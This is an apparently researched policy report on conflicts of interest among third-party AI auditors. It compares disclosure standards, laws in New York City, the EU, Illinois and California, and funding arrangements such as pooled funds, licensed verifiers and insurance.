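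That isn't necessarily a mistake. A reviewer who has the whole manuscript can judge the methods directly, and the papers by conflicted authors may have been just as good. But a manuscript can look sound even if its authors left out an unfavourable experiment or chose a convenient question, and a conflict of interest is a reason to suspect they did. Readers of a redacted AI assessment can examine even less than the reviewers could, so they need the disclosure more but have fewer ways to act on it.

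### What researchers can do with disclosures

Researchers can use disclosures to look for bias across many studies, even when individual readers make poor use of them. In the 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely than other studies to report favourable results and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 64 of 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies would do so.

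The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving which treatment. Companies may have tested their drugs against weaker alternatives, withheld unfavorable studies or written generous conclusions. In sponsored studies, the conclusions were less likely to agree with the results. Companies may also have chosen to test drugs that were more likely to work, which would produce better results without any bias.

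An AI evaluator's report can document its methods carefully and meet every condition on computing, time and transparency even if the developer steered the evaluator towards an easy question. Researchers would need many reports with comparable disclosures to detect a pattern of such steering, much as they needed India's records of rating agencies' other sales to find that those sales had affected ratings.

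### Who follows AEF-1

Few evaluators are known to have used the standard in its first year. The AI Evaluator Forum cites three cases of early adoption: Transluce's mental health evaluation, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and the principles of SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. METR used the checklist again for its November assessment of Anthropic, and Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

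These evaluators are probably among those that least need a standard, since they already publish more about their terms than most. No one appears to have published a count of how many other reports could have used AEF-1 but didn't, and evaluators complete the checklist themselves. Bak-Coleman's search of contributors' websites may be the closest so far to an outside check, but he was looking for failures, so his cases can't show how common failures are.

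No published study appears to have compared findings from AI evaluations done under such rules with findings from those done without them. A simple comparison would be misleading because careful evaluators are more likely to adopt the rules. The Forum could test the checklist more fairly by randomly assigning half of evaluation teams the present version and the other half a version with added questions about recent jobs, job negotiations and relatives' shares. It would soon learn how many conflicts the present version misses, and whether teams that expect the extra questions choose different people.

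## What independence does the law require of AI auditors, and is it enforced?

Nobody can fine an evaluator for a wrong answer on AEF-1's checklist, but a law can provide a regulator and a penalty. No frontier AI developer has yet undergone an audit required by law. However, New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the European Union began requiring audits of the largest online platforms at about the same time.

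### Hiring software in New York City

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor examine the tools every year, and they must publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. The auditor calculates how often a tool selects people of each sex and racial group. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a low one can still comply.

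The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. They also disqualify one who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has "a direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest" in either. As written, these rules are stricter than AEF-1's duty to disclose, but the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

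In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these audits at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply doesn't have to tell anyone, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

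The same discretion may have distorted the results that employers did publish. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. Most of the tools may have been fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 also had an incentive to conclude that the law didn't cover its tool. If such employers withheld their audits, readers would see only the favorable ones, even if every auditor was honest.

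Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every public audit from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 in the whole city and reported extensive difficulty locating them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing, the comptroller's office said in a notice reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025).

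If all the possible breaches were real, the department caught about 6 percent of them. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports fines of $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a full year could cost an employer $546,500. At a 6 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most about $33,000. An employer might well prefer that to publishing a ratio that invites a discrimination lawsuit.

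Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. The evidence so far mainly concerns missing audits rather than biased auditors, so it can't show whether the ban on financial interests works, though an agency that overlooks a missing report is unlikely to notice an auditor's undisclosed shares.

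### Online platforms in the European Union

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 37 restricts several financial ties that Local Law 144 does not. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

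Under these limits, a large accounting firm can still do plenty of other business with a platform. Ernst & Young carried out the first of these audits for both Google and Meta, and it also audits both groups' financial accounts. The act allows this because financial audits aren't among the services it restricts. An auditor in that position could lose more than one contract by offending the client, which raises V in the shading condition.

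The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned of this kind of dependence in 2021, before the act passed. They argued that because so few companies would be buying audits, the auditors might come to serve those companies' interests. The warning applies more strongly to frontier AI, which has even fewer large developers.

The first reports, which platforms published in late 2024, were less deferential than this might suggest, and many gave a negative overall opinion. However, a single negative finding on any of the act's duties makes the overall opinion negative, so an auditor could fail a platform over something minor and still be lenient on what mattered most. The duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, is a better test of deference because it is vague and expensive to meet. Critics have objected that auditors relied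 on benchmarks the platforms supplied when judging such duties. Some auditors also declined to give an opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. That may have been prudent, but it left readers without an outside judgement on some of the most disputed questions.

The published reports name their auditors, so researchers could test for bias as they did with India's rating agencies. They could check whether auditors that do other work for a platform reach milder conclusions on the vague duties than auditors that don't, and whether a platform's results change when it switches auditors. With only about two dozen platforms, researchers would need several years of reports.

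### Illinois, California and Virginia

Three American states passed laws in 2026 that prepare for third-party audits of frontier AI, but only Illinois requires developers to be audited. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the annual audits begin on January 1, 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

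The main independence rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) bars a developer from retaining an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". The amendment allows the developer to pay the auditor, but not to make the payment depend on the results. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same two rules in the act as passed.

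The amendment doesn't define "financial interest". On a plain reading, Anthropic couldn't hire Goodfire while owning part of it, but OpenAI could, because Anthropic's investment doesn't give OpenAI and Goodfire an interest in each other. The ban wouldn't cover a donor's shares either. It is less clear whether it covers an individual auditor's shares, because it applies to the organisation that the developer retains. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, which suggests that the drafters expected some to remain. It is also unclear whether a firm that sells advice to a developer has a financial interest in that developer, and a court may have to decide.

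The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including the duty to follow a safety framework that the developer wrote, which is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. The amendment lets the developer make the redactions itself but requires it to describe and justify them. It also lets the state attorney general request the report, but only in redacted form. The redactions might therefore remove the passages that would show a regulator whether the auditor had softened its findings.

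California instead began with the auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject in September, including SB 813, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, lists "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed" among the criteria. These organisations may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", but they can't accept a fee that depends on the result. They must report relevant changes in their funding to the state every year.

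Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. The law gives them a modest incentive to do so, because a court may consider an audit as evidence if someone sues over harm caused by AI, though it doesn't have to treat the audit as conclusive.

The other Californian law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It has the broadest independence wording of the state laws. According to a digest of the bill published by CalMatters, an auditor must turn down an audit if any financial, business, employment or other relationship seems likely to compromise its impartiality. The auditor also can't accept or negotiate for a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

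That rule would stop Ellen from auditing a company while discussing a job there, but it probably wouldn't apply to much of the work evaluators do now. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the registry uses the same definition, METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models wouldn't count as a covered audit.

Virginia has no independence rule yet. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires a legislative commission to study whether the state should create a framework for independent verification organisations. The law took effect on July 1, 2026. The Transparency Coalition, which has advised legislators on such bills, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. Earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York only require large developers to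 describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins.

### The EU's code and its power to appoint experts

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce their systemic risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Besides running their own tests, signatories promise to have qualified "independent external evaluators" test these models.

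The Code treats evaluators as independent if they don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and if the developer doesn't control their conclusions. California's criteria omit financial dependence from the equivalent list and instead require that financial relationships not affect the auditor's judgement. The European wording is easier for outsiders to check, because the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer is easier to measure than the effect of that income on the evaluator's judgement. But the Code doesn't define what share of income counts as dependence.

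A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already shown to be acceptably safe, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The field has only a few hundred specialists, so a developer could sometimes truthfully say it found no one, but it might also set terms that the best evaluators would refuse.

The European Commission's AI Office doesn't have to rely on evaluators chosen by the developer, because Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. The experts must have "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models", so one with a large stake in Google would have trouble qualifying to evaluate an Anthropic model. The Illinois ban covers only interests between the auditor and the developer that hires it.

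This is the strictest independence rule now in force for frontier AI. The Commission can use the power only when the information it has requested isn't enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. Developers and the evaluators they choose still do the routine testing.

### The White House Accord

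In the United States, six companies made a broader promise on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. The Accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside assessment and a board committee to oversee the rest.

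The "Super Intelligence" safety accord between Trump and six AI companies has only one rule on outside assessment. Each company promises to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the company's controls and monitoring work as intended (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

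At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they didn't agree on when the auditors must finish. An auditor needs a standard to check against, but each company may hire its auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due. The auditor could start by helping to write those standards, and would then later be assessing its own advice.

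Avani Desai, the head of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls, made a similar point in November. She complained that the Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, tests a narrow part of them and then issues a favourable report. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, independent review of their work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

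Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so Desai has a financial interest in rules that favour accredited firms. A strict accreditation rule might exclude a small nonprofit such as METR, which has more experience of testing frontier models than most accounting firms. Her complaint about the Accord's wording is still correct, and anyone can check it against the two-page text. A company could satisfy the Accord by hiring a firm that it partly owned, advised or planned to buy, as long as it called that firm independent.

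### Proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the AI newsletter Transformer. None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, including Illinois's audit rule.

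These proposals give the government different amounts of control over who assesses a model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a favourable report from a developer's own auditor would matter less. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so auditors might have no common federal standard to apply.

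The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, devoted part of one subtitle to independent verification by private bodies.

Anthropic has been circulating a weaker bill, which Politico published in October. TNW reported that under this draft evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If licences were required, a regulator could revoke the licence of an evaluator that hid a conflict of interest. Licensing could also keep new evaluators out of a field that has too few, which is a reasonable argument against it. But Anthropic would be among the companies these evaluators assessed, and it would benefit from having more of them to choose from.

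The draft would also override some state laws, possibly including the only one that requires audits. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Illinois avoids duplication through a Senate amendment that lets a developer comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits about as strict as those in Illinois.

### Who can enforce the rules

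| Rule | Timing | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | The city's consumer and worker protection department | $500, then $1,500, for each violation |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | First audits published in 2024 | European Commission | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from January 1, 2028 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million each |
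| California, SB 813 | Criteria and procedures due by January 1, 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Suspension or loss of designation |
| California, AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | The same agency, which can refer cases to the attorney general | Removal from the registry |
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers began in August 2026 | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
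| White House Accord | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Nobody | None |

The Code of Practice is voluntary, so the fines in the table are for breaching the AI Act itself. A signatory that skipped outside evaluation would have to show in some other way that it had met its duties under the act.

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the $3 million that Illinois could charge for a repeat violation. The Illinois fine would be a negligible expense for a developer of that size, even if it paid every year, though it might care much more about the publicity.

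None of the fines in the table applies to auditors. If an auditor in Illinois softens its report to keep a client, the attorney general cannot penalize it under the act, although other laws against fraud might apply. California's designation and registry do put the auditor's own business at risk, which raises R in the shading condition. The two approaches would work better together, but at present, of the two states, only Illinois requires audits and only California can strike off auditors.

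The Accord may have some indirect legal force. A company that falsely told customers or investors that an independent auditor had checked its controls could face a case under consumer protection or securities law, and Anthropic is now a listed company. The lack of a definition of "independent" would make such a case harder to win, because the company could argue that its auditor met some reasonable definition.

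New York City's experience suggests that employers will use any freedom a law gives them to decide that it doesn't apply to them. Frontier developers in Illinois will have much less of that freedom because the thresholds are numerical, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, and the Senate amendment requires the state to publish a list of those that have filed. The EU also publicly names the platforms that need an audit, and those platforms have generally published one. Illinois can therefore expect developers to produce the required audit reports.

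It will be harder to tell whether those reports are independent. The state has given that job to its attorney general and its emergency management agency, neither of which specialises in AI. The amendment requires each audit report to list the people who worked on it, so officials could start by looking up those people's recent jobs and known investments, much as Bak-Coleman did for AEF-1. This might take a few days a year, since there are only a handful of large developers to cover.

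## Who could pay instead of the assessed company?

From 2028, Illinois will let a developer choose and pay its auditor, and will rely on officials to notice if the auditor is lenient. Lawmakers could instead stop developers from choosing their auditors. The best evidence on how this might work comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the audit firm, which is supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The system already had safeguards like those now proposed for AI. Auditors needed a certificate, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

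In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly moved about half of 473 plants around two cities to a new audit system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

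The colleges also repeated measurements at some plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but when the colleges measured again, 59 percent did. These plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably inventing some of their measurements.

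The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in waste water and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this drop, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

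The experiment can't show which change produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all four. Testing every combination would have left about 30 plants in each of 16 groups, too few for a clear answer. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The flat fee was also nearly double the usual price, so some auditors may have done better work just because they were paid enough to do it. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. Without random assignment, for instance, a plant could still have looked for a lenient auditor.

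AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in several ways. A second technician could check a reading by measuring the same chimney about ten days later with the same equipment, but two honest AI evaluators may disagree widely. Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was deliberate, so the results are weak evidence about unconscious bias. Pollution probably fell because the regulator was known to cut off the electricity of the worst offenders. An honest report on an AI model might change much less if no regulator acts on it.

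### Who chooses, who pays and who can dismiss

The main proposals for AI differ more in who chooses the assessor than in whose money pays for the work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the assessor | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Developers together | The administrator | The fund's income depends on the industry's spending |
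| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Ministers or legislators | Political pressure |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer, by switching; the government, by revoking a licence | Verifiers may compete to be lenient |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, though the developer can change insurers | The insurer has little reason to study losses it won't have to pay |
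| Philanthropy | Usually the evaluator itself | Donors | Donors, by not renewing a grant | Donors may own AI shares |
| Customers or investors | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer | Buyers who already depend on a model or own the shares may prefer good news |

### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes the arrangement closest to the Gujarat system. Each leading developer would pay about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. For a top company, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run it, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would provide the initial money. Koivula worked at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI. Both organisations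 grade AI companies' safety practices, so they might hope to receive some of this money.

Suppose five developers spend $40 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion a year on computing. A levy of 0.05 percent on that spending raises $50 million a year for an audit fund. The fund commissions two audits of each developer at $4 million per audit and picks the assessors by lottery from a list of qualified organisations. It then picks one of the ten audits at random and pays a second assessor $4 million to repeat it. That leaves $6 million for administration.

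This would prevent a developer from hiring the evaluator most likely to pass its model, or from commissioning several reports and publishing the best. It would also remove most of the reason to soften a report. In the earlier example of shading, an evaluator would lose $1.5 million in expected fees if it was honest and $1 million in expected penalties if it was lenient. Under the lottery, an honest report can't cost the evaluator its next contract, so it would no longer lose the $1.5 million. If a second assessor would recognise a softened report half the time, the repeat audits also raise the chance of detection from 5 percent to almost 10 percent, and the expected penalty to about $1.95 million. That would be enough to deter an evaluator who could gain $1.5 million from leniency in some other way, such as through a job offer.

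The repeat audits would be less useful for measuring bias. At one a year, the fund would need a decade to collect ten comparisons, and some of the disagreements would be honest differences of judgment. In Gujarat, the researchers could compare hundreds of pairs of readings.

A shortage of assessors would weaken the lottery too. Suppose only six organisations qualify. If two have financial ties to the largest developer and a third has just audited it, the lottery has three names left. The developer could befriend all three or hire their best people. Assessors who check each other's work might also be lenient, because the one they check this year could check them next year. Gujarat's checkers came from colleges that never competed for the same plants. In AI, a government institute could check the assessors' work.

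The fund's income would also depend on the industry's total spending on computing. If developers slowed down in response to the fund's reports and that spending fell by 40 percent, its income would drop to $30 million. After the same administrative costs, it could afford six audits instead of eleven. Basing the levy on average spending over several years would make the drop more gradual. Koivula and Tlaie seem to intend payment to be voluntary, in which case the largest developer, which would supply $20 million of the original $50 million, could threaten to leave. A legal duty to pay would remove that threat, but a separate legal duty would be needed to make developers open their records to the lottery's winner.

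Frequent lotteries would also waste effort, because an assessor can spend weeks learning how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this start-up work is substantial. A three-year term that the developer couldn't end early would preserve most of the assessor's independence.

### Government testers

A government could collect the levy and do the testing itself. Trout (2024) proposed a similar charge for a different purpose, in which the government would cover AI disasters and charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the computing it used. Taxpayers already pay for Britain's AI Security Institute, which Brundage and colleagues say has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, more than the whole hypothetical fund.

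Public testers can use classified information about weapons, and developers can't replace them with another tester. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a review of nine industries in which governments, or private assessors they appointed, tended to play a larger part where risks were high and information was sensitive. They also warn that too much government involvement can make testing less efficient, and that a public institute could lose its funding when government budgets shrink.

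Politics is the main new source of pressure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026). A tester who works for such a government may feel pressure to justify a decision its leaders have already made. Published criteria and a fixed term for the institute's head would help protect the institute from this pressure.

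A government could also act only as a broker. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access to models on behalf of outside evaluators. The evaluators would then depend less on the developer's goodwill, and officials would see the contracts.

### Licensed verifiers that developers choose

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set safety goals and license private firms to check that developers meet them. Developers would have to hire one of these firms but could choose which. The government would test the firms' work and could revoke the licence of any that performed badly. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the developers that would have to hire such a firm.

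The argument for this arrangement is that competition would attract engineers and investors to building better safety tests. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can hire enough of the best engineers or take the financial risks this work needs. They expect some nonprofit evaluators to become companies and look for investors, which would create more conflicts like Goodfire's.

In an earlier version, Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the government would enforce a common standard, and verifiers would compete on things like price rather than on how well they met public goals. That could work for self-driving cars, because a regulator can count accidents. Enforcing the standard is much harder for rare catastrophes, because years could pass before anyone noticed that a verifier's standards had slipped.

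Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies and argues that competition would drive verifiers towards leniency. Weil adds that a government with enough expertise to police the verifiers would have much less need for them. Hadfield and Clark answer that supervising five or ten verifiers takes less work than supervising 1,000 companies. This is a good answer for AI in general but a poor one for frontier AI, where there might be as many verifiers as developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers would struggle to support a competitive market.

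How the government pays the verifiers could also matter. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare a bounty for each unsafe developer that a verifier catches with a payment that the verifier receives unless the government finds that it missed something. The bounty can discourage good testing. Suppose good testing costs a verifier $1 million and either scheme pays $3 million. If developers behave safely whenever they face a good verifier, that verifier earns no bounties and loses $1 million. Under the second scheme, it makes $2 million, while a careless verifier risks losing its payment. The second scheme works only if the government finds enough of the failures that verifiers miss, which requires something like Gujarat's repeat measurements.

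American lawmakers have mostly adopted the version in which the developer chooses its verifier. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to hire a licensed verifier "of its choice", according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The Commerce Department would set standards for the verifiers' independence. Connecticut passed a law in the spring creating a pilot programme with up to five approved verifiers, Weil reports. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises an OpenAI proposal that would let developers hire an auditor that has no government licence. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, says it takes no corporate donations.

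Verifiers would probably have to recruit from the companies they check. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off verifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of such people on the staff. These rules would reduce conflicts among the staff, but the verifier would still need to win the developer's next contract.

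### Insurers with their own money at risk

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, which pays other people for harm that the developer causes. The insurer would assess the risk itself or hire an evaluator, and it would lose money if the assessment was too optimistic. In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks that arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, whereas frontier AI could hurt many people who never chose to use it.

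Suppose a developer must carry $2 billion of insurance and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a loss at least that large. The insurer should expect to pay an average of $20 million a year in claims. If a lenient evaluator puts the chance at half a percent, the insurer may charge only about $10 million and lose $10 million a year on average, so it has a good reason to pay for a second opinion.

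If the developer also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $100 million a year. The insurer's expected payout is only $200,000 a year, because its coverage stops at $2 billion. The insurer would therefore have little reason to study the worst danger. Weil recognises this problem and would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of extreme risks. He argues that many precautions, such as better containment of models during tests, reduce both kinds of loss.

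Insurers don't always insist on safety, even when their own money is at stake. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that critics have found insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. A developer could also shop for the least demanding insurer. Trout proposes a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialist insurer that they own together. He would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns.

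If AI developers jointly owned their insurer, each would have a stake in its rivals' safety. Large American law firms already insure one another this way, although they compete for clients (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). But the companies being assessed would then own the evaluator's employer. They would want strict checks on one another, but might all resist a precaution that was expensive for everyone. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from an insurance requirement, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

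CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that many insurers are reluctant to take on these risks. Weil replies that the industry insured satellites before it had any record of losses, and that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. New insurers would still need technical advice, probably from the same few evaluators. Evaluators and insurers already have ties. Brundage and colleagues list Rajiv Dattani, the METR board member, as affiliated with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

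AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, which would also shift some of the risk to investors. Investors would receive regular payments from the developer but could lose the money they put up if a defined disaster happened. They would want an accurate assessment before buying a bond, but anyone who later hoped to sell it would prefer a reassuring one.

### Donors, customers and investors

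Donations already support METR and several other evaluators, and they can pay for work that no company would commission. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors can also have ties to the industry. AVERI, for example, has accepted gifts from current and former non-executive employees of AI companies. Miles Brundage told Fortune (2026) that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Some may own shares in the companies AVERI audits.

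Businesses that buy AI could demand audits before signing a contract, as Brundage suggested in the same interview. A bank that spends $100 million a year on a model could easily afford one. But it would mostly want to know whether the model works reliably for its own uses, and would gain little from learning whether the model helps strangers make weapons. A bank that had already built its systems around the model might not want to hear about any problems with it.

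Governments are also large customers, and they have a duty to people who never use the product. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public contracts, especially in health and defence. A defence ministry could then choose the auditor itself and add the audit's cost to the contract price.

Investors could also pay for assessments, but each would rather let others pay, as fund managers do with stock research. Those who already own shares in the company may also prefer a favorable assessment.

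Brundage and colleagues list most of these alternatives and combinations of them, but don't recommend any one payment model because there is so little evidence. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention.

### The case for letting developers pay

Developers have the money and stand to gain the most from their models. Thurnherr and colleagues accept this as an argument for making developers pay most of the cost of evaluation. Brundage and colleagues counted about 21 to 50 staff at METR, very few people to examine an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars. Regular fees would let evaluators hire more people and plan beyond the next grant.

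Assessments under a contract with the developer can also start quickly. OpenAI announced its pilots in mid-November, and the one with Transluce was due to start within weeks, while the first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away. A developer that has paid for an assessment has some reason to give the evaluator the access it needs to finish.

Developers may also be better than a lottery at matching evaluators to problems. Most frontier safety expertise is inside these companies, according to Fortune (2026), and their staff know which questions are hardest to answer. A simple lottery could assign specialists in deception to test a model's knowledge of viruses. Separate lotteries for each speciality would prevent this, but some might have only one or two qualified entrants.

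It could be safer for developers to pay their evaluators if buyers cared about the evaluators' reputations. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's corrupted market. But a reputation for leniency was also valuable there, and false reports were common.

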